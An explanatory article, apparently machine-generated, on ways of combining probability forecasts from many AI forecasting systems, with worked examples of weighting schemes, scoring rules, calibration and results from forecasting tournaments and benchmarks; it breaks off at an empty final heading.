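# Stake-weighted and model-weighted ways of combining forecasts from many AI systems

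## AI forecasters, weights and scores

Forecast aggregation means combining several forecasts of the same event into one. Statisticians and economists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly with forecasts made by people or statistical models. Language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now also produce probabilities for events such as elections, company results and wars, and they do it so cheaply that a single question can have hundreds of forecasts. Combining them requires giving each forecast a weight, which determines how much it counts. The weights can be equal, or they can depend on each model's past results, the confidence each system expresses, or the amount each system stakes on the question, as in a betting market. Researchers disagree about whether staking makes the combined probability more accurate or reintroduces errors seen in racetrack betting.

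### What an AI forecaster is

An AI forecaster is a language model together with its prompt, search tools and sampling procedure (how many times the model answers, and how those answers are combined). It outputs a probability for an event. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, calls the added parts a "scaffold", a program that leads an ordinary model through a long research process. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, similarly identify a forecaster by its model version, its prompt and the information it receives, so one model with two prompts counts as two forecasters.

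Metaculus, a website that hosts forecasting tournaments, ran 65 simple AI forecasters of its own in a contest in early 2026. For each question, the program searches the internet for news, then gives a language model the question, the rules for settling it and a summary of the news. A prompt of about 30 lines instructs the model to write down how much time remains, the outcome if nothing changes, one way the event could fail to happen and one way it could happen, and then to give a probability. The program does this five times and submits a combination of the five answers. GreeneiBot2, which won the contest, is more elaborate. It runs several research tools in parallel and takes screenshots of the pages that will settle a question.

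There are many AI forecasts because they are cheap and quick to produce. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a team of superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy, costs thousands of dollars and needs weeks. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a human forecaster who also works with an AI forecasting firm, estimates that a language model does a week's worth of human research in half an hour. Once somebody has built an AI forecaster, swapping in another model or prompt takes little work. Peng and colleagues used forecasts from 313 configurations in ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects forecasts on questions that are still open, and grouped closely related configurations together, which left 91 families.

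The best AI forecasters now perform about as well as the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on December 1 that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). But four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot.

Wilson also scored a team of all 274 bots, which trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. The choice of forecasts to combine therefore mattered far more than whether people or machines made them.

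ForecastBench results are similar but more open to dispute. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Some questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters receive the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August 11 and found none that beat that price after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters did not beat it either. One concern is that AI systems copy the market price. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, cites a correlation of 0.994 between the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model,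 and the market prices it had received.

### Four kinds of weight

A pool is a group of forecasters whose probabilities are combined. (In betting, a pool is the money wagered on all outcomes of an event.) In a pool of n forecasters, forecaster i outputs the probability pᵢ and has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1.

Under equal weighting every forecaster counts the same, so each weight is 1/n.

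Model weighting gives each distinct model one fixed weight, regardless of the question or how many copies of the model are running. The weights may be equal or learned from the models' past results. In a pool with twenty copies of one model and one copy of another, weighting every copy equally gives the first model 20/21 of the total weight. Model weighting with equal weights gives each model one half, and the twenty copies share the first model's half.

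Confidence weighting bases a forecaster's weight on the certainty it reports or shows, and the forecaster loses nothing if it is wrong. A system might output a confidence rating with its probability, or the person running the pool might measure how far the probability is from one half.

Stake weighting sets a forecaster's weight to the amount it puts at risk on the question, divided by the total that all forecasters put at risk. This penalises misplaced confidence, because the forecaster can lose its stake under the pool's payout rule. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, favour stake weighting over confidence weighting. They argue that models often misjudge how confident they should be, and that a company can have its model exaggerate its confidence to gain more influence or reward.

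Weights based on confidence or stakes change from one question to the next, whereas equal weights and model weights can be fixed before anyone has read the question. Adjusting weights to each question is useful because a model that is good at forecasting elections may know little about drug trials.

### From weights to one probability

Weights still need a formula. The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

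P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The log-odds pool first converts each probability to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), takes the weighted mean of those, and converts the result back:

L = w₁ ln(p₁/(1−p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1−pₙ))

P = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.9 has about 2.2, and 0.99 has about 4.6. The scale stretches near the ends, so a forecast close to 0 or 1 moves the log-odds pool more than it moves the linear pool. At exactly 0 or 1 the log-odds are infinite, so a single such forecast determines the combined forecast. Peng and colleagues need a special rule for this case. The combination is 0 if one forecast is 0 and none is 1, and 0.5 if the pool contains both a 0 and a 1.

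Suppose five AI forecasters give an event the probabilities 0.90, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.40. With equal weights the linear pool is 3.25/5 = 0.65. The five log-odds are 2.197, 0.847, 0.619, 0.405 and −0.405, with a mean of 0.733, and the log-odds pool is therefore about 0.675. Now let the forecasters stake 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10 units, with the 60 coming from the forecaster at 0.90. The linear pool becomes

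0.6 × 0.90 + 0.1 × (0.70 + 0.65 + 0.60 + 0.40) = 0.775.

The other two kinds of weight each need an extra assumption to give a number. For model weighting, we assume that the forecasts of 0.90 and 0.70 come from the same model and that the four distinct models count equally. For confidence weighting, we assume that each weight is proportional to the forecast's distance from 0.5.

| Weighting | Weights, in order | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
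|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.20 each | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| Model | 0.125, 0.125, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.613 | 0.631 |
| Confidence | 0.42, 0.21, 0.16, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| Stake | 0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.775 | 0.812 |

The same five forecasts can combine to anything from 0.61 to 0.81. Most of that spread comes from the choice of weights, and the choice of formula adds two to four percentage points. Some people also extremize, moving the combined probability away from 0.5 to undo the caution that averaging creates. Learned weights can have the same effect. Peng and colleagues do not require their weights to add up to 1, and in a log-odds pool a total above 1 moves the result further from 0.5.

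### Scoring a probability

A single outcome cannot prove a forecast of 0.65 right or wrong, because the event either happens or does not. Forecasters therefore use scoring rules and compare average scores over many questions.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and scores closer to 0 are better.

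| Combined probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log, event happens | Log, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (equal weights) | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | −0.431 | −1.050 |
| 0.775 (stakes) | 0.0506 | 0.6006 | −0.255 | −1.492 |

If the event happens, the stake-weighted forecast wins under both rules, and if it does not, the equal-weighted one does. To see which is better in the long run, let q be the true probability of the event and f the forecast. The expected Brier score is

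q(1−f)² + (1−q)f² = (f−q)² + q(1−q).

The second term depends only on how uncertain the event is, so no forecaster can change it. The first term is the squared difference between the forecast f and the true probability q, and it is zero only when f = q. The better forecast is therefore the one closer to q. The midpoint between 0.65 and 0.775 is 0.7125, so across many questions with forecasts and stakes like these, weighting by stake would improve the Brier score only if the events happened more than 71.25% of the time.

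The formula also shows why a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating its honest belief. Luo and colleagues call rules with this property strictly proper, which is the standard term. The log score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes extreme errors more heavily. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.01, the Brier score is 0.980, and after a forecast of 0.001 it is 0.998, which is hardly any worse. The log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and the log score has no lower limit. Metaculus uses the log score to compare bots with professionals. On a question that resolves Yes, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(bot probability/professional probability). An average of −0.26 therefore means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about a quarter of one percent less probability than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025 the average was −20.03, or about 18% less probability.

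### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen. Betting pools tend to overrate unlikely outcomes and underrate likely ones, a miscalibration called the longshot bias.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of miscalibration. Peng and colleagues compute it by sorting forecasts into ten bins of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). In each bin, they find the gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin. Suppose 60 of a forecaster's 100 forecasts fall in one bin and average 0.65, and 45 of those events happen. That is 75%, so the gap is 0.10. The other 40 fall in another bin and average 0.25, and 10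 of those events happen, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The measure is crude because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel out, and a single event going the other way can create a gap of 0.10 in a bin of only ten forecasts.

A worse problem is that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know nothing about any particular question. In the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes. Imagine a bot that output 0.33 every time. All its forecasts would land in one bin, their average would be 0.33, the frequency would be 0.33, and the ECE would be zero. It would also give a routine sales figure the same chance as a coup. (The figure would not have been hard to guess in advance, as about 70% of questions on the main Metaculus site resolve No.)

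This bot's Brier score would be 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.221, only a little better than if it answered 0.5 throughout. A second bot might sort the questions into two halves, one where 60% of the events happen and one where 6% do, and give exactly those probabilities. Its ECE would also be zero, but its Brier score would be 0.148. The second bot's forecasts move away from the base rate, a property called sharpness that the first bot's forecasts lack. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about base-rate forecasts in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, and note that proper scores reward calibration and sharpness together.

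A comparison of weighting rules therefore needs both a Brier score and a calibration measure such as ECE. Weighting by stake could move the pooled forecast away from the base rate on the right questions, improving its Brier score while slightly worsening its ECE. It could also make every forecast more extreme without good reason, which would worsen both scores.

In the five-forecaster example, the result depends on how much weight goes to the forecaster at 0.90, which staked 60 units. A defender of equal weights would say that no available signal is reliable enough to justify such a large share. Somebody who prefers model weights would want to see that model's record first. Luo and colleagues want a weight to reflect how much a forecaster expects to outperform the rest of the pool on the question. This can differ from confidence, because a model may be very sure of something that every other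 model also knows. A stake may also be large only because the forecaster has a lot of money or little fear of losing it.

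## The case for equal weights

People who favour equal weights point out that averaging cancels part of the forecasters' errors, whatever their skill. They add that equal weights need no track record, while measuring who forecasts better takes a long one, and weights learned from a short record often do more harm than good. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of pooling back to the statistician Francis Galton, who visited an ox-judging competition in 1906 and found that the average of 787 guesses was very close to the ox's weight.

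### Why a pool beats its average member

Let P be the plain average of the forecasts p₁ to pₙ, and let y be the outcome, 1 or 0. Each forecaster's error splits into two parts, its distance from the pool and the pool's own error:

pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − P) + (P − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(pᵢ − y)² = (pᵢ − P)² + 2(pᵢ − P)(P − y) + (P − y)²

Now average this over all the forecasters. The distances from an average always sum to zero, so the middle term vanishes, and rearranging the rest gives

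(P − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − P)²

The squared error of an equally weighted pool equals its members' mean squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Variance cannot be negative, so the pool's Brier score is never worse than its members' average score, and it is better whenever their forecasts differ.

For the five forecasters in the earlier example, whose average is 0.65, the numbers are as follows.

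| Forecast | Squared distance from the pool | Squared error if the event happens | Squared error if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0625 | 0.0100 | 0.8100 |
| 0.70 | 0.0025 | 0.0900 | 0.4900 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0.1225 | 0.4225 |
| 0.60 | 0.0025 | 0.1600 | 0.3600 |
| 0.40 | 0.0625 | 0.3600 | 0.1600 |
| Mean | 0.0260 | 0.1485 | 0.4485 |

If the event happens, the pool scores 0.1485 − 0.0260 = 0.1225. If it does not, the pool scores 0.4485 − 0.0260 = 0.4225. Either way, the pool scores 0.026 better than the members do on average. It does not beat the best member. If the event happens, the forecasters at 0.90 and 0.70 both score better.

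How much averaging helps depends on where the true probability lies. The identity still holds if we replace the outcome y with the true probability q. If q is 0.70, the members' mean squared distance from it is 0.0285, and subtracting the spread of 0.0260 leaves 0.0025 for the average. If q is 0.95, the members' mean squared distance is 0.1160, and subtracting the same spread leaves 0.0900. All five forecasts are then too low, and averaging cannot fix an error that they all make in the same direction. Wang and colleagues note that forecasts on opposite sides of the truth are ideal but rare, because forecasters usually work from overlapping information with similar methods. AI forecasters are especially prone to correlated errors.

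The identity also holds for any other weights that add up to 1, as long as both averages use them. If the event happens, the stakes from the example give a weighted error of 0.0793 for the members and a weighted spread of 0.0286, so the stake-weighted pool scores 0.0506. The identity therefore supports pooling, but it does not favour equal weights over others. To defend equal weights, one has to show that better weights are hard to find.

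### The forecast combination puzzle

In theory better weights exist. In 1969 the economists Bates and Granger worked out the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error. For two forecasters whose errors average zero and are uncorrelated, with variances σ₁² and σ₂², the best weight on the first forecaster is

w* = σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²)

The more accurate forecaster gets more weight. With more than two forecasters, or with correlated errors, the formula for the weights uses the whole covariance matrix of the errors, which has to be estimated from past results. That matrix has 55 distinct entries for ten forecasters and 15,051 for 173.

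Economists and statisticians then spent decades comparing such weights with plain averages, which did surprisingly well. In the 1982 M-competition, a contest on 1,001 time series, the simple average outperformed the individual forecasting models, according to Wang and colleagues. Clemen's 1989 survey of the early literature found that simple averages often beat more refined combinations. In the later M4 competition, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly series, ahead of many machine learning methods. A 2013 study of forecasts for GDP growth and unemployment found few schemes that beat the simple average. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) credits Stock and Watson with naming this result the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004.

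Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, use estimation error to explain why equal weights often beat estimated ones. Forecasters have to estimate the best weights from a limited number of past forecasts, and the errors can be large enough to cancel the gain over equal weights.

A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose one forecaster's errors have a variance of 100 and another's 121, and the errors are uncorrelated. The best weight on the better forecaster is 121/221, or about 0.548. The combined error then has a variance of 54.75, while an even split has a variance of 55.25. Perfect knowledge of the two forecasters' skill therefore improves on ignorance by less than 1%. A weight w that misses the best one adds

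(σ₁² + σ₂²)(w − w*)²

to the variance. An even split misses by 0.048. With 30 past forecasts to learn from, and normally distributed errors, an estimated weight typically misses by about 0.09, and the variance rises to about 56.5, which is worse than the even split. The estimated weights only break even after about 110 past forecasts.

The result reverses when the forecasters differ a lot. If the variances are 100 and 400, the best weight on the more accurate forecaster is 0.8, which gives a combined variance of 80, against 125 for an even split. Estimating the weights from ten past forecasts is enough to bring the variance under 90. This matches the conclusion that *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) draws from Smith and Wallis, that a simple average can beat estimated weights if the best weights are close to equal.

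Yes-or-no questions make skill harder to measure, because most of a Brier score comes from chance. If every question in an independent set has a true probability of 0.65, a forecaster who always gives 0.65 has an expected advantage of only 0.0025 per question over one who always gives 0.60. On any single question, the gap between their scores is either 0.0375 in the better forecaster's favor or 0.0625 against. It would take about 1,450 questions for the expected advantage to reach two standard errors, and the professionals and bots in Metaculus's tournaments have about a hundred questions in common.

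Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) point out in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the usual derivation treats the weights as fixed, when in practice they are random because they depend on the sample. With random weights, the combination can be biased even if every forecast in it is unbiased, and its variance is larger than with fixed weights. The forecasters, or the world, may also change after the record ends. This matters for AI forecasters because Metaculus allows bot makers to swap in a new model or prompt in the middle of a tournament, so a bot's record may come from a program that is no longer in use.

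*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that the evidence for the puzzle is weaker than it seems, because the standard tests have little power to detect gains from better weights. Two combinations of the same forecasts share most of their errors, and noise in the underlying forecasts can hide even a large difference due to the weights. A test that finds no improvement over equal weights may therefore have missed a real one. According to the paper, more efficient estimation can avoid the problem. This is a fair criticism of using "no significant difference" as an argument for equal weights, but it weakens the estimation-error argument less, because that argument depends on the size of the record and would hold even with a perfect test.

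### Twelve models and 31 questions

The first well-known test with language models dates from late 2023, and its models are now long out of date. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, put 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament to twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and several small open models. They asked each model each question three times, within 48 hours of the question opening, and compared the median of all the answers with the median forecast of the tournament's 925 human participants.

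The median, or middle forecast, treats every forecaster alike and is less affected by extreme values than the average is. If the forecaster at 0.90 in our example had answered 0.999, the average would have risen from 0.65 to 0.67 and the median would have stayed at 0.65. But the error identity does not apply to medians. If three forecasters give 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and the event happens, the median scores 0.81, much worse than the members' average of 0.54.

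The models' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.20 and the human crowd scored 0.19, a difference well within chance (p = 0.85). The models' median also did better than a constant forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25. But with only 31 questions, the equivalence test could rule out only gaps between the models and the crowd larger than about 0.08, which is more than the median's lead over the constant forecast.

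The individual models' scores ranged from 0.15 for GPT-4 to 0.38 for Coral, a Cohere model, and averaged about 0.23. The pool did better than its average member and nine of the twelve models. The three models that beat it included both versions of GPT-4. Putting all the weight on GPT-4 would have worked better, but the available record contained no reason to pick it in advance. An earlier study by two of the same researchers had found that GPT-4 did not significantly outperform a constant forecast of 50%. Apart from Coral's poor score, the differences among the models were not statistically significant.

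Averaging also improved calibration. Schoenegger and colleagues measured calibration as the squared gap between forecasts and observed frequencies across bins, so lower is better. The pool scored 0.041, and only Falcon-180B did better. The pool was still miscalibrated because the models were biased towards "yes". Their mean forecast was 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Reweighting models that share this bias would not remove it.

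In a second experiment, a simple average worked better than leaving the models to weigh the human crowd's forecast themselves. The researchers showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the crowd's median and let each model revise its forecast. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14, and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. But a plain average of the model's forecast and the human median scored 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2, both significantly better than the revised forecasts.

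### How many bots to average

The Metaculus tournaments provide a larger and more recent test. In *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, Wilson (2026) analysed the tournament that ran from January to April 2026, in which 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. The professionals had three days for each question, and the bots forecast in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' answers.

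Metaculus ranked the bots by their total score on the questions the professionals had not answered and formed each team from the top of the ranking, so a team of ten was the top ten bots. A team picked on the 99 questions the professionals did answer would have included bots that were merely lucky on them. Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts with equal weights, using the median for yes-or-no questions, a rescaled median for multiple-choice questions, and an average of the distributions for numeric ones.

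| Bots combined | Score against the professionals, spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Best bot alone | −4.51 |
| Top 2 to top 10 | around −2 |
| More than 10 | falls, then levels off at around 50 bots |

The best bot alone typically gave the actual outcome about 4.4% less probability than the professionals did, and the small teams gave it about 2% less. Adding the second-best bot to the best one improved the score. Teams of four scored highest, but the differences among teams of two to ten were too noisy for Metaculus to call any size the best. In Metaculus's main comparison with the professionals, the team of ten scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. That interval includes the best bot's score of −4.51, so the evidence suggests, but does not establish, that a small team does better than the best bot.

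The decline in larger teams is clearer, and it appeared again in the summer tournament. The full field of 274 bots scored −12.08 there, compared with −0.26 for the top ten, and Wilson found that teams of 30 or more also did worse than the top ten.

Adding a weaker forecaster to an equally weighted average can still improve it, up to a point. Suppose ten forecasters have independent errors that average zero, each with variance s². Their average has variance s²/10. An eleventh forecaster with variance t² changes this to (10s² + t²)/121, which is an improvement only if t² is less than 2.1s². For a pool of n forecasters the limit is (2 + 1/n)s², so a newcomer can be about twice as bad as the existing members, in squared error, and still help. On a leaderboard that runs from the best bots to the worst, some bots will exceed that limit, and each of them makes an equally weighted average worse.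 Medians follow a different formula, but they also get worse once there are enough weak bots to shift the middle forecast.

Similarity among the weaker bots probably made things worse. More than a third of the bots in the spring tournament were Metaculus's own, and nearly all of them used the same prompt. With one vote per bot, errors caused by that prompt counted dozens of times.

Larger pools can also do better. Funk (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, studied forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths that modelling teams submitted to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Adding more models made the combined forecast more accurate and more stable. Picking models with better past performance gave no consistent advantage, and greater diversity among the models had no clear effect. The results probably differ because research groups that model epidemics are closer in skill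 than the entrants in an open bot tournament. A model that did well in one wave of an epidemic may also do badly in the next.

### Choosing the pool is also weighting

The good results for equal weights in the Metaculus tournaments therefore depend on choosing the bots first. The spring team used past scores to give ten bots a weight of 1/10 each and the other 163 a weight of zero, which is a crude form of weighting by track record. The pool that gave every bot the same weight scored −12.08 in the summer.

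A defender of equal weights can reply that the data support only a crude rule. The spring tournament's ten highest-ranked bots had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide, so Metaculus could not tell them apart. Finer weights within that group would mostly have reflected luck. The same record was enough to distinguish strong bots from weak ones. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a short record improved on an even split only when skills were far apart.

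A cut-off by total score also excludes some forecasters that might deserve a place. The bot futuresearch had an average score that would have put it in the top five, but it answered only 51 questions and finished 41st. Its high average may have been luck, which ranking by total score guards against. Metaculus also points out that a bot that is excellent in one narrow field and poor elsewhere will rank low overall, so the team loses its forecasts even on the questions it forecasts best.

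## The case for weighting models by their track record

Averaging the ten best bots from a leaderboard uses their track records only crudely. People who favour model weighting want each model's weight to reflect how accurate its past forecasts were. The main objection, that short records give bad weights, is weaker for AI forecasters than for people because an AI forecaster can answer thousands of questions.

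### Learning weights from resolved questions

The method needs a set of questions with known outcomes and every forecaster's probability for each of them. An analyst finds the weights that would have given the combined forecast the best score on this training set, then applies them to new questions. Because the weights were chosen to fit the training set, they usually score better there than on new questions, so the analyst has to judge them on a separate test set.

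Suppose forecasters A and B both answered the same 40 questions and gave only forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2.

| A's forecast | B's forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Simple average | Learned pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 10 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Let a and b be the weights in a linear pool. Minimising the Brier score over the 40 questions gives two equations:

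13.6a + 10b = 10.2

10a + 13.6b = 8.4

Here 13.6 is the sum of squared forecasts for each forecaster, and 10 is the sum of the products of A's and B's forecasts. The right-hand sides are the sums of A's and B's forecasts for the events that happened. The solution is a = 0.644 and b = 0.144. A gets more weight because A's forecasts separate the events that happened from those that didn't better than B's do.

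The weights sum to 0.788, not 1. The forecasts average 0.5, but only 15 of the 40 events happened, so the fit also scales the forecasts down. The simple average has a Brier score of 0.205 on these questions. Multiplying the average by 0.788 lowers the score to 0.192, and moving weight from B to A lowers it further to 0.181. A little over half the improvement therefore comes from rescaling, which has nothing to do with which model forecasts better.

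In a linear pool, weights that sum to less than 1 pull the combined forecast towards 0, which helps if the models overestimate the probability of "yes". In a log-odds pool, they pull it towards 0.5.

Logistic regression is a common alternative. It multiplies each forecast by a coefficient, adds a constant, and converts the total to a probability with the logistic function, as the log-odds pool does. The analyst chooses the coefficients that give the best log score on the training set, usually with a penalty on large coefficients to reduce overfitting. A coefficient can be negative, in which case a higher forecast from that model lowers the combined probability.

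### Cooke's classical model

Weighting forecasters by their record is much older than language models. In the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the "classical model" for combining the judgments of human experts. Analysts have since used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

Before the experts estimate the unknown quantity, they answer test questions from their own field. One panel estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella (the answer was 200). For each question, every expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If a calibrated expert answers 20 questions, about one true value should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th.

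*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gives the formula for an expert's weight, which is the expert's calibration score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are. The calibration score is the p-value of a test that compares how many true values fell in each interval set by the expert's quantiles with how many were expected to. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The combined forecast is a linear pool using these weights.

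Small changes in the counts change the p-value a lot. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62, and one with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores about 0.006. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about a hundred times the weight of the second.

Weighting by performance on test questions outscored equal weights in 44 of 45 studies from before 2006. But as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, the comparison used the same questions and formula that had set the weights.

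*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) ran a fairer test on 33 newer studies. It learned the weights from 80% of each study's test questions, scored the combined forecast on the rest, and averaged the results over every such split. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 42 of them.

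Those wins are on a combined score that multiplies calibration by narrowness. In these data, equal weights were better calibrated, with an average calibration score of 0.54 against 0.43, but performance weights won overall because they gave much narrower ranges.

Other researchers had found weaker results. Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, learned the weights from the others and predicted the answer to the removed question. Cooke's weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Using the same method, Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for Cooke's weights in 28 studies but none in a larger set of 40.

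Colson and Cooke reply that the method is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the record has equal numbers of heads and tails. Removing one tail gives the expert who favours heads four times the other's weight, so the pool gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. The bias is real, but the example also shows how much a single question can change such weights.

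The weights are unstable in real panels too. Cooke and colleagues calculated weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the 16 test questions in a study of ice sheets. Eight of the 20 experts got weight in at least one of these selections, and seven of those eight had weights that ranged from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that the evidence supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

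Short records are the obvious cause. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Bolger and Rowe objected that ten test questions are too few, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. The 33 studies had between 7 and 17 questions each. A record holds even less information when its questions are related. In three social science studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 test questions held as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

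Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ in skill. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times and compared the shuffled panels with the real one. In 20 of 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels. Chance would produce about 2.5 such studies. But as the forecast combination puzzle shows, equal weights can do better than performance weights even when skills differ, if the record is too short to measure the difference. The test therefore does not support their inference that equal weights cannot be as good as performance weights.

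Results from epidemic forecasting are also mixed. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) found that performance weights made little difference to forecasts of cases. For US deaths, the weights improved or worsened the combined forecast depending on how the researchers filled in missing forecasts, for both computer models and human forecasters.

### Pairs of weaker models

AI forecasters can supply the long records that expert panels lack. Peng and colleagues used such records to test whether two weaker models can together match a stronger one. They put 70 AI forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18. Everyone in a group had forecast the same set of at least 1,000 yes-or-no subquestions.

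In each group, they randomly split the subquestions into two halves, one for learning weights and one for testing. The model with the lowest Brier score on the test half became the benchmark. They then combined every pair of the other models, 1,121 pairs in total. Each pair got its own weights, which could not be negative but did not have to sum to 1.

| Rule | Pairs at least as good as the best model (Brier) | Pairs at least as good as the best model (ECE) | Pairs at least as good as both members (Brier) |
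|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pool | 315 | 772 | 1,073 |
| Simple mean | 70 | 271 | 736 |
| Learned log-odds pool | 84 | 291 | 1,022 |
| Log-odds mean | 52 | 313 | 689 |

Learned linear weights matched or beat the best model in 28% of pairs, against 6% for the simple mean. They also had a lower Brier score than the simple mean in 949 of the 1,121 direct comparisons. Calibration improved too, although Peng and colleagues fitted the weights only to the Brier score. With learned linear weights, 69% of pairs had an expected calibration error no worse than the best model's, against 24% for the simple mean.

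At least one pair matched or beat the best model in 11 of the 16 groups, but this counts the best pair in hindsight. The 28% figure is more relevant to somebody who has to pick a pair in advance. The benchmark was also picked in hindsight, which made it harder to beat.

Adding more models did not help much. The number of groups with a successful pool was 11 for pairs, 12 for pools of three, and 11 each for pools of four and five. In one group that Peng and colleagues examined closely, the best pool had a Brier score of about 0.152 at every size.

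Longer records seem to help. In groups with at least 4,000 shared subquestions, learned linear weights matched or beat the best model in 65 of 97 pairs, and the simple mean did so in 12. Those groups also contain different, mostly older models, so the length of the record may not be the only reason.

### How much of the gain is rescaling

The fitted weights suggest that rescaling accounts for much of the gain. In the five groups where Peng and colleagues found that pairing helped most, the best pair's weights sum to between 0.66 and 0.79. One of these pairs weights Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.53 and GPT-4o at 0.13, so its combined forecast can't exceed 66%, even when both models forecast 100%.

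In the seven groups that include Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from late 2025, the best pair's weights sum to between 0.99 and 1.06. The newer models apparently needed little rescaling, and pairing helped them less.

The clearest case comes from a separate analysis of financial questions. One of the best "pairs" has weights of 0.54 and 0.00, so it is a single model's forecast multiplied by 0.54. Its Brier score was 0.201, compared with 0.247 for the best model in its group.

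Peng and colleagues tested whether rescaling alone could explain the gains from combining models. They recalibrated each weaker model separately with Platt scaling, which multiplies a forecast's log-odds by one fitted number, adds another, and converts the result back to a probability. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the group's best model in 7 of 16 groups, but matched or beat the best pair in only 2. Combining two models therefore usually improved forecasts more than rescaling one model did.

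The control leaves out an important comparison with a rescaled version of the group's best model. Learned pairs benefit from rescaling, but their benchmark is that model's raw forecast. We do not know how many of the 315 successful pairs would still beat a rescaled benchmark.

The random split also makes the test easier than real use. The training and test questions come from the same period, and a combined question, such as one about rain in two cities, can have subquestions in both halves. The weights would probably do somewhat worse on next month's questions.

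### Leaked answers in the record

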